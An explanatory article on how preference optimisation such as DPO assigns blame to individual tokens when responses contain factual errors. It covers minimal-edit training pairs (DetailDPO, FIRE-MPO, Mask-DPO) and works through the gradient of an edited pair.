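# Token-level credit assignment in preference optimisation for reducing factual errors

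## What is preference optimisation, and why does it blame correct words for factual errors?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A person or a program marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training then makes responses like it more probable and responses like the other less probable. Developers apply it after a model has learned from large amounts of text, mainly to shape helpfulness, tone and safety. Since 2023 researchers have also used it to make models state fewer falsehoods. The difficulty is that the comparison covers a whole response, often hundreds of words long, while the error may be a single year, unit or surname. Credit assignment means deciding how much each part of a response contributed to the judgement that it was good or bad. Token-level credit assignment does this for each token, the smallest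 unit of text that a model produces.

Those units, tokens, are words or parts of words. A language model takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any text of ordinary length that product is minute, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

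$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds −0.69 to the total, and one with probability 0.01 adds −4.61.

### The DPO loss

*WildTrace* (2026) lists three methods commonly used to train a language model after its first, general phase of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates well-made answers. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for answers it has sampled itself. The third method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Before DPO, developers used human comparisons to train a separate network, called a reward model, to score responses. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language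 model to produce responses with high scores. DPO needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Its data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Its goal is the same as that of the older procedure, namely high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when preference training began. The constant β sets the price of drift. For any reward function $r$, the best model under this goal has a known form:

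$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Now the pair comes in. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards counts, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Training then minimises, averaged over all pairs,

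$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response: its log-probability under the trained model minus that under the reference model. Multiplied by β, it is the implicit reward of the response. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a small one leaves it free to move and to over-optimise, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, explains.

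Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the DPO loss directly in this token-by-token form. A response of 200 tokens has 200 terms in the sum but only one label. The gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the parameters, is also a sum over tokens. It raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, with the same weight for every token, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. This weight is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round.

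### Nine true sentences and a false one

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Marie Curie. One answer has ten sentences of twenty tokens each. Nine are correct, but the tenth dates her second Nobel Prize to 1921 instead of 1911, an error of, say, two tokens. A second answer contains no errors, so it becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected one.

At the first training step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so all log-ratios are zero and the sigmoid gives one half. With β = 0.1, every token of the rejected answer therefore gets a downward coefficient of 0.05. Of the 200 tokens, 180 belong to true sentences, 18 are the harmless remainder of the false sentence, and 2 are the wrong year, so 99% of the downward terms apply to tokens with nothing wrong in them. These terms differ in effect because each coefficient multiplies the token's gradient,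 which is almost zero if the model already predicts the token with near certainty. The wrong year may well be among the less certain tokens, but so are many of the correct names and dates in the other nine sentences.

The loss also does not favour the right fix, which is to make only the wrong year less likely. Lowering the total log-probability of the wrong year by 1 widens the margin between the two responses by 0.1 and reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.644. Lowering the log-probability of each of the 200 tokens by 0.005 has the same effect on the margin and the loss.

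Some of the misplaced blame cancels when a true sentence appears in both answers in similar words, because the upward push on one copy offsets the downward push on the other. But two independently sampled biographies seldom choose the same facts and phrase them alike, so a correct sentence about radium that appears only in the rejected answer gets a downward push with little to offset it. Misplaced blame can also cancel across the data set. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO performs some credit assignment unaided, and prove that its per-token rewards can represent any token-level reward function, up to changes that don't affect which model is optimal. Their proof concerns what the trained model could represent. To learn such a reward function from one preference label per response, the model needs many pairs in which the same error recurs while the surrounding text changes. A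 specific factual error, such as a wrong date for one prize, probably doesn't recur this way, although a bad stylistic habit does.

The chosen response can contain errors too. If it has eight true sentences out of ten and the rejected response has six, DPO trains the model to make two false sentences more likely and six true ones less likely. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that this ambiguity remains unless each response is wholly right or wholly wrong. Their method, *Mask-DPO*, leaves the false sentences in the chosen response and the true ones in the rejected response out of the loss.

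### Errors against a document, errors of memory

The term "factual error" covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as correspondence to the real world. If the prompt includes a company report in which revenue fell by 4% and the response gives 11%, that is a faithfulness error. The wrong date for Curie's prize, produced without a source document, is an error of recalled knowledge. A summary that silently corrects a mistake in its source is true but unfaithful. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the field along the same line, though usage is not settled. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, treats hallucination and low factuality as separate problems, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align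 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition a benchmark adopts determines what it measures. The distinction matters for training because the right value for a faithfulness error is usually in the prompt, where a checker can find it and the model can copy it, whereas a model that makes an error of recalled knowledge may never have learned the right value.

To count either kind, researchers need a unit smaller than the response. The most common choice is the atomic fact, a short statement with one piece of information, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made the basis of a measure. An evaluator breaks a response $y$ into its list of atomic facts $A_y$, checks each against a knowledge source $C$ such as Wikipedia, and computes the share that has support:

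$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. This definition assumes that whether a fact is supported is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 individuals and obtained scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one label per sentence would often be too coarse. An automated version came within two percentage points of the human scores. *OpenFActScore* (2025) later rebuilt the measure with open models.

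FActScore measures only precision, so a model that states just three safe facts scores 100%. The average also excludes refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts.

### How few tokens are wrong

In their paper on *BALTO*, a method for token-level reinforcement learning, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) first ran a pilot study to measure how much of a response is wrong. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answer questions from FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark whose answers must rest on supplied numerical evidence. They then marked the tokens responsible for faithfulness errors. On average, 2.77% of a response's tokens were wrong, and the median was 1.87%. In a 300-token response, that is about eight tokens at the mean and six at the median.

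Many responses contained errors, but the errors made up little of the text in each one. The team sampled eight answers to each question, and 94.7% of these groups contained at least one answer with an error. Groups in which five or more answers had errors accounted for 76.6% of all errors. A developer who builds preference pairs from such data therefore has many answers to reject, and nearly all of the text in them is correct.

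The percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the errors. When people checked 90 samples from three data sets, 81.3% of the claims the model had flagged were real errors, and it had caught 92.4% of all the errors. The study also covers only one model on one kind of task. Errors were much denser in the biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023, where roughly a third of the atomic facts lacked support in Wikipedia. Some errors also can't be traced to particular words. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and found that ten contradicted a Wikipedia sentence in a particular word, such as a number, date or name. Seven others, such as a film credit, had no basis on the relevant page, so there was no correct word to substitute.

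### From whole responses to finer labels

Response-level training can work despite misplaced blame. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* with a procedure called FactTune. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, then scored every response for truthfulness. They formed all possible pairs of responses to the same prompt, which gave about 13,000 pairs for each task before they discarded ties. The higher-scoring response in each pair became the chosen one, however small the difference. One version of FactTune scored responses with FActScore. Another used no reference texts and took the consistency of a model's repeated answers as a proxy for truth.

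| Llama-2-7B, facts per response | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| FactTune, scored by FActScore | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| FactTune, scored by model confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

With FActScore labels, errors in biographies fell by more than half while the number of correct facts rose. Because FActScore also produced the training labels, it could have inflated the measured improvement, so people also checked answers from the older Llama-1 model. In their ratings, the accuracy of biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%. The case for finer labels is therefore that they might use more of the signal and preserve more true content than response-level DPO, which remains the baseline for comparison.

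Later work applied preference labels to smaller units of text. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) ranked whole responses by FActScore, found that models trained on such pairs did poorly on unfamiliar data sets, and added preferences between atomic facts. Gu and colleagues labelled sentences in 2025, and Li and colleagues labelled tokens in 2026. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) observe a similar problem in mathematics, where a rejected solution may contain correct intermediate calculations that standard DPO makes less likely along with the mistake.

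DPO has lost ground. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, list a DPO stage for Llama 3 and Tülu 3 from 2024 and for Olmo 3 from 2025, but none for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5, all from 2026. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers dates the change to DeepSeek R1, the January 2025 model that made large-scale reinforcement learning central; preferences then moved into the reward. This history rests on published recipes, and the closed laboratories publish little. Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among recent users of DPO or a close variant, and thinks the method can produce a solid model but not the best one. Its purpose has also shifted. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs with a deliberately wide gap in quality, meant to improve reasoning beyond what supervised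 fine-tuning achieves.

Reinforcement learning also penalises correct words for factual errors, as DPO does. GRPO, a common algorithm, gives each sampled response one score and uses it to assign every token in the response the same advantage, a signed weight that determines how strongly the token is encouraged or discouraged. Li and colleagues point out that when a few wrong figures make this weight negative, the update also suppresses the correct facts around them, and because there are far more correct facts, the penalty on them can outweigh the correction.

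## How are training pairs built so that only the facts differ?

One remedy keeps the DPO loss unchanged and changes the data. In a minimal-edit pair, the chosen and rejected responses are identical except for one or a few factual spans, so the opposing gradients on the shared words largely cancel, leaving mainly the contrast between the right fact and the wrong one. A person or program usually creates such a pair by editing an answer, either to correct an error or to insert one.

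### Corrections by hand

At first, people edited the answers by hand. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Annotators took its answers to about 1,400 prompts and rewrote only the passages that did not match the picture. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% involved objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers.

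They argue that this labour is worthwhile because two responses can differ in the behaviour people want, in superficial habits that happen to accompany it, and in random variation in wording. A ranking of two independent answers mixes all three, whereas a correction leaves mostly the first. In their tests, 200 corrected pairs reduced hallucinations about as much as 2,200 ranked pairs from another project.

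On 146 test questions that people checked, the share of answers with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 34.8%. The share with any kind of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but about half of that drop came from fine-tuning the model on VQAv2, an ordinary set of questions and answers about images, which alone brought the rate to 65.1%. Fine-tuning did not reduce object errors, so that improvement came from the corrected pairs. Yu and colleagues also changed the loss to give corrected segments five times the weight of the rest. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, a difference of two points, or about three answers out of 146, so most of the improvement beyond fine-tuning came from the pairs rather than the weighting.

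A stronger model can replace the annotators. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the original as the rejected response and the revision as the chosen one. But the instruction asked for better clarity, correctness and engagement, and GPT-4 Turbo revised for all three. The two responses in a pair scored only 43 out of 100 on Jaccard overlap, the share of their combined words that both contain. This was the highest overlap among the data sets compared, but the pairs were still far from differing only in a fact.

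### One detail changed at a time

DetailDPO instead starts with correct answers and corrupts them. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, designed it for compliance checks. The model receives one to fifteen regulatory documents and a question, such as whether a hydrogen storage site meets the rules. It must return a verdict and the relevant requirements, each with a quotation from its source. DetailDPO therefore targets faithfulness errors.

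Liu and colleagues treat a requirement as a record with five slots, and an error in each slot is a type of its own.

| Error type | Correct | Corrupted | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | at most 70.0 MPa | at most 75.0 MPa | multiply the number by 0.8–0.9 or 1.1–1.2 |
| Unit | 70.0 MPa | 70.0 bar | swap the unit, keep the number |
| Scope | stationary storage | all storage systems | broaden or narrow the phrase |
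| Obligation level | operators shall hold a certificate | operators should hold a certificate | swap the keyword |
| Condition | certificate required above 50 MPa | certificate required | alter or drop the clause |

A program builds each pair from a correct response and an error type. It lists the details in the response that this type of error can affect, picks one at random and corrupts it using the rule for that type. It copies every other token unchanged. The original becomes the chosen response and the corrupted copy becomes the rejected one. A set of documents with one question yields up to five pairs, one for each error type.

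In a threshold pair, for example, both responses begin "Storage pressure shall not exceed". The chosen response continues with "70.0 MPa" and the rejected one with "75.0 MPa", and everything after that is the same. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, the two responses differ in a single token.

The program cannot produce this pair, although the pair follows the paper's illustration of a threshold error. The rule changes a number by at least 10%, and 75.0 is only 7% above 70.0. A corrupted value would lie between 56.0 and 63.0 or between 77.0 and 84.0. The 75.0 comes from an error the untrained model made. The question described a facility operating at 75.0 MPa, and the model reported that figure as the legal limit.

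The edits are also less uniform than the definition suggests. A unit swap changes one or two tokens, but dropping a condition deletes a whole clause and shifts every token after it. An edit can also miss a repeated fact. In the paper's sample output, the limit of 70.0 MPa appears in both the stated requirement and the supporting quotation. If the program changes only the requirement, the rejected response contradicts its own quotation, and a model might learn to avoid that contradiction without learning to consult the regulation.

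### Results on the regulatory benchmark

The training and test data come from 172 real documents and 150 synthetic ones generated by a program from templates. The real ones are 65 Chinese national standards, 31 parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations and 76 EU regulations, though the team had to reconstruct some of the Chinese texts from public metadata and clause structures. Liu and colleagues built 13,000 pairs from these documents, with 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. No document in a test sample appears in training. Three experts marked the correct details, with moderately good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). For the synthetic documents, a program supplied the answers and people checked a sample.

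The main measure is the detail error rate (DER), the share of details that the model gets wrong across all the test samples:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{|\{d \in D : \hat v(d) \neq v(d)\}|}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of all details in the test samples, $v(d)$ is the correct value of detail $d$, $\hat v(d)$ is the model's value, and the bars denote the number of members in a set. Numbers and units must match exactly after both are converted to a standard format. For scope, obligation level and condition, the rule computes F1, a measure of word overlap between the two phrases, and accepts a match at 0.8 or above. People decide the cases between 0.7 and 0.9.

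This rule can miss small errors in long phrases. Changing "shall" to "should" in a five-word phrase gives an F1 of exactly 0.8, so a person has to catch the error. In an eleven-word phrase, the same change gives 0.91, and the error passes as a match. How often this happens depends on the length of the annotated phrases, and it would inflate every method's scores, not just DetailDPO's.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. "Generic DPO" in the table means the standard loss with rejected responses that are not minimal edits.

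| Detail error rate | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Generic DPO | DetailDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All details | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Unit | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Scope | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Obligation level | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Condition | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The overall error rates for the trained models varied by about 0.01 across three runs, so the gap of 0.04 between the two kinds of DPO is probably real. The share of correct compliance judgements also rose, from 65% before training to 77% with generic DPO and 82% with DetailDPO. DetailDPO also lowered the error rate on other models, from 0.22 to 0.08 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 0.14 to 0.06 on the 72-billion one and from 0.31 to 0.13 on Llama-3.1-8B. For these three models, however, Liu and colleagues compare DetailDPO only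 with no training, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of the pairs themselves.

DetailDPO improves on generic DPO by six points on thresholds, four each on units, scope and obligation level, and three on conditions. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to gradient concentration, meaning that most of the parameter update comes from the tokens that differ. They argue that a number is short, so the training signal stays on a few tokens, while a scope phrase spreads it over more. The threshold result fits this explanation, but the unit result doesn't, because units are as short as numbers and yet their error rate fell by only 21% relative to generic DPO. That was the smallest proportional drop of the five types, while the scope error rate fell by a third. The paper doesn't report run-to-run variation for individual types, so one-point differences between them may be noise.

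### What the comparison isolates

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the generic DPO baseline's training data, so it is unclear how much of DetailDPO's gain over that baseline comes from the minimal edits. According to one passage, all the fine-tuned baselines use the same training data as DetailDPO and differ only in the objective. Another describes the rejected responses for generic DPO as randomly generated. Both methods use the DPO objective, so if they also shared the pairs, the main difference between them would disappear. Most likely, they used the same prompts and chosen responses but different rejected responses.

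On that reading, the baseline may be weak. A randomly generated response could differ from the chosen one in length, format and general quality, and a model can learn to prefer the better-formed text regardless of its figures. A stronger baseline would sample two full answers from the model and reject the one with more wrong details, as Tian and colleagues did with biographies. The paper reports no such baseline, so its result shows that minimal edits beat arbitrary rejected responses, but not whether they beat well-chosen ones.

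The other baselines raise a similar problem. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, had an error rate of 0.14. If SimPO was trained on the minimal-edit pairs, as the statement about shared data implies, those pairs gave it almost no advantage over generic DPO, and something else would have to explain part of DetailDPO's lower error rate of 0.11.

Part of DetailDPO's advantage over generic DPO may come from a second term in its loss. This supervised term, with a weight of 0.5, trains the model to reproduce correct quotations from the source, including their numbers and units. Without it the error rate rises to 0.12, so the term accounts for about one of the four percentage points that separate DetailDPO from generic DPO, if the baseline lacked it. The baseline probably did lack it, because its F1 score for citations was 0.64, close to the 0.66 that DetailDPO scored without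 the term and well below the 0.73 it scored with it.

The remaining ablations, which each remove one component, add little evidence about the pairs. The error rate is 0.13 without the synthetic documents, and updating all the parameters instead of a small set of added ones (LoRA) gives 0.11. DetailDPO without minimal edits has an error rate of 0.15 and matches generic DPO on error rate, accuracy and citation score. It appears to be the same experiment under another name, so it doesn't independently confirm the effect of the edits. A fair estimate is that minimal edits reduced the error rate on this benchmark by about three percentage points compared with a weak baseline.

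### Editing the model's own answers

DetailDPO starts from reference answers that experts or programs prepared, whereas FIRE-MPO starts from the model's own output. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) use FIRE-MPO in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* for vision-language models that answer questions about medical scans and write X-ray reports.

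The model first answers a question, and GPT-4o-mini compares the answer with the known correct one. If the answer is wrong, an edit replaces only the erroneous statement, and the edited version becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. If the answer is right, the original becomes the chosen response, and an edit inserts a plausible medical error to make the rejected one. For X-ray reports, Gemini 3 Flash may change at most two or three words per sentence, must keep the format, and may not just swap synonyms such as "clear" and "normal". A second pass marks the phrases that differ, and the preference loss counts only those. FIRE-MPO also shows the model a copy of each scan with noise over the relevant area and reverses the preference for that copy, to discourage correct guesses that have no visual basis.

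Pairs that differ only in their facts are meant to keep the model from learning style instead. Medical data sets come with reference answers, so developers often use the reference as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But references tend to be short and structured, while models write long explanations. When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained a model on such pairs, it learned the style of the references. It became better at telling chosen from rejected responses and its answers shrank to the length of the references, but its medical accuracy barely changed.

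They then varied the style of the pairs while holding the loss fixed, and measured accuracy on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images.

| Style of the pair | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference as chosen, model's answer as rejected | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both in the style of the reference | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the style of the model | 63.6% | 58.1% |

The mismatched pairs did worst on both sets. On SLAKE, matching the styles raised scores by five to seven points, whichever style was used. On VQA-RAD, the reference style led by three points, and the model's own style was hardly better than the mismatch. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues attribute this to the short answers in VQA-RAD, which leave little room for style to differ. The results support the rule that the chosen and rejected responses should match each other in style, which is narrower than "edit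 the model's own answers". DetailDPO's pairs follow this rule because the rejected response is a near-copy of the chosen one.

FIRE-MPO's experiments also measure the effect of the pairs separately from that of the loss, which DetailDPO's do not. On SLAKE, switching from reference-style pairs to edited model answers raised plain DPO's score from 62.0% to 64.3%. Replacing plain DPO with the FIRE-MPO loss then raised it to 68.1%, a larger gain.

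The source of the training responses mattered a great deal in another experiment. Gu and colleagues built pairs for Mask-DPO, their method that leaves misleading sentences out of the loss, by sampling whole responses and pairing the most factual with the least factual. They tried three sources for the responses and tested the resulting models on questions about unseen topics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.19% before training.

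| Source of the training responses | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 548 | 161 | 77.53% |
| Another model (InternLM2-7B) | 419 | 297 | 59.43% |
| The model itself, but with the source document in view for the chosen side only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.43% |

The last row is surprising because the chosen responses were written with the document in view and should have been the most accurate of all, yet training on them left the model worse than before. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two prompts was the cause. The untrained model produced 937 sentences on this test, while the trained one produced 2,224, most of them false. The chosen responses probably contained specifics that the model could read in the document but could not recall, so it learned to supply specifics even without the document. DetailDPO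 avoids this problem by including the documents in the prompt for both responses.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, give a reason why training on borrowed text has so little effect. Suppose training raises the chosen response's probability from 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model to 10⁻¹⁰. The log-ratio is then 46, and with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 4.6. If the rejected response's probability has not changed, the weight on further updates drops from 0.5β to 0.01β. The model would still produce the chosen response only once in ten billion attempts, but more DPO training on the pair would have almost no further effect.

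This objection applies most strongly to fully rewritten answers. When a single span is corrected, only the tokens in that span need to become more probable, and the model may already give the right value a fairly high probability. Even so, Yang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning on corrected and reference answers, then running DPO with the fine-tuned model as the reference. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, 34.7% of responses from their original seven-billion-parameter model contained hallucinations. Fine-tuning alone reduced this to 23.2%, DPO alone to 22.6%, and the two in sequence to 11.6%.

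A developer can also get nearly minimal pairs from the model without any editing. *HII-DPO* (2026) samples many descriptions of an image, uses an object detector to find those that mention absent objects, and keeps pairs that share an opening and diverge at one sentence. The model wrote both descriptions in each pair, but the contrast is coarser because the whole sentence differs, not just the wrong word.

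### Invented errors and real ones

Programs can easily corrupt thousands of answers, but the model then trains on mistakes it might never make. Earlier research on error detection suggests that this mismatch matters. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared the errors in machine-written news summaries with errors produced by simple rules, such as swapping names, numbers and pronouns. On one data set, 60% of the real errors introduced material absent from the article. On another, most real errors misreported an event because the model had compressed or merged sentences, whereas the rules produced errors about events almost solely by swapping pronouns. Detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on real ones.

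Training on synthetic errors that closely match real ones may still not prepare a model to correct real errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) wrote rules to reproduce the errors that small models make in multiplication. The rules could generate 99% of gemma-3's real errors token for token. They inserted such errors into worked solutions and trained the model to detect and correct them. It then detected 83% of the inserted errors, but only 20% of those that arose when a model worked through the problem itself. Wu and colleagues conclude that real errors depend on their context in ways that random insertion misses. Because the experiment used supervised training on arithmetic, it is only indirect evidence that preference training on factual text could have the same problem.

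Planted errors also seem easier to spot. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes false answers that models gave unprompted and others that they gave when told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models were worse at telling the unprompted ones from accurate answers. The model being trained may therefore already rank a response with a planted error below the chosen one, in which case it would learn less from the pair.

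DetailDPO's synthetic threshold errors can differ from the errors the model actually makes. In one example, the untrained model wrote 75.0 instead of 70.0 because 75.0 was in the question. The training rule ignores the other numbers in the prompt and multiplies the correct one by a random factor, which might give 80.5, a figure that appears nowhere in the documents. Such a pair still helps, because raising the probability of 70.0 lowers the probability of the alternatives, including 75.0. But part of the update goes into suppressing a number the model was already unlikely to write. Taking the wrong value from elsewhere in the prompt would be closer to the real error, but the paper's ablations include no such variant. The other four error types look more realistic. In the examples that Liu and colleagues show, the untrained model writes "should" for "shall", drops a pressure condition, extends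 a rule for stationary storage to all systems, and gives a capacity of 500 kg as 500 m³.

Training on planted errors reduced the model's own errors, despite any mismatch between the two. The detail error rate, which counts mistakes in answers the model writes itself, fell from 0.28 to 0.11. It is unknown whether pairs made from the model's own mistakes would have reduced it further. FIRE-MPO's data contain both corrected and planted errors, but its published results do not separate their effects.

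## Does the gradient really concentrate on the changed tokens?

Liu and colleagues attribute DetailDPO's results to the gradient concentrating on the changed tokens. This follows partly from algebra, because everything before the edit drops out of the update, and at the edit itself the update acts only on the right token and the wrong one. It is less clear how much the unchanged tokens after the edit contribute, since they do not cancel exactly and there can be hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that these tokens contribute little, and a measurement to confirm it. However, the proof assumes its conclusion, and the measured ratio, on its most natural reading, is too low to support it.

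### The gradient of one pair

For one preference pair the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u = \beta[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities have no gradient, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

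The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ is the weight that all tokens share, so any concentration must come from the bracket. If both responses have $T$ tokens, the bracket is a sum over positions, $\sum_t \Delta_t$, with

$$\Delta_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

A minimal-edit pair consists of a prefix (the shared tokens before the edit), the edit, and a suffix (the shared tokens after it). In the pair with limits of 70.0 and 75.0 MPa, where each digit is a separate token, the prefix ends with the digit 7. The edit is the second digit, 0 or 5. The suffix is the decimal point, the last 0, "MPa" and the rest of the answer.

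### Prefix, edit and suffix

In the prefix, each token and all the text before it are the same in both responses, so the two gradients are identical and $\Delta_t = 0$, however long the prefix is. The pair therefore gives no training signal on the digit 7, and a model that tends to write 60.0 is not corrected at the digit where it goes wrong. The gradients cancel exactly only if the computation is deterministic. Liu and colleagues list a dropout rate of 0.1, which means that training randomly switches off a tenth of the inputs to the added parameters. Some noise remains unless the same inputs are switched off for both responses.

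At the edit, the text so far is still the same but the next token differs. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities $p_v$. Raising the log-probability of a token $k$ requires this push on each logit:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v = k] - p_v$$

Suppose the model gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.6, the digit 5 a probability of 0.3, and all other tokens 0.1 between them.

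| Logit | Gradient for the chosen "0" | Gradient for the rejected "5" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1 |
| "5" | −0.3 | +0.7 | −1 |
| All others together | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The probabilities cancel because both columns subtract the same ones. The difference is exactly +1 on the right token, −1 on the wrong one and 0 elsewhere, whatever probabilities the model assigns. With training on the chosen answer alone, the gradient would depend on those probabilities. As Dutulescu and colleagues point out, the absolute values in a single token's logit gradient add up to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the model already gave the token "0" a probability of 0.99, the sum at that position would be 0.02 for the chosen answer alone, but 2 for the pair. Only the common factor $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ scales down the pair's gradient.

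The clean result holds only at the first differing token. For example, the corruption rule can turn 70.0 into 80.5, which changes the first and last digits. Before the last digit, one response reads "70." and the other "80.", so the two sets of probabilities for that digit differ and no longer cancel.

The same thing happens throughout the suffix. "MPa" follows 70.0 in one response and 75.0 in the other. Both gradients favour "MPa", but the model computes them from different contexts. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be its predicted distributions after the chosen and rejected text, $\mathbf{e}$ the vector with a 1 for the shared token and 0 elsewhere, and $J_w$ and $J_l$ the matrices that describe how the logits respond to the parameters in each context. Then

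$$\Delta_t = J_w^\top(\mathbf{e} - p_w) - J_l^\top(\mathbf{e} - p_l) = J_w^\top(p_l - p_w) + (J_w - J_l)^\top(\mathbf{e} - p_l)$$

The first term on the right is small when the edit barely changes the prediction. The second term is small when the model is nearly certain of the token in the rejected text, or when it processes the two contexts almost the same way.

For "MPa" both conditions probably hold. If its probability is 0.98 after 70.0 and 0.97 after 75.0, and the remaining probability is spread in much the same way, the absolute values of $p_l - p_w$ add up to about 0.02, a hundredth of the push at the edit. But 200 such tokens after the edit could together produce twice the push at the edit, if their pushes all pointed in the same direction.

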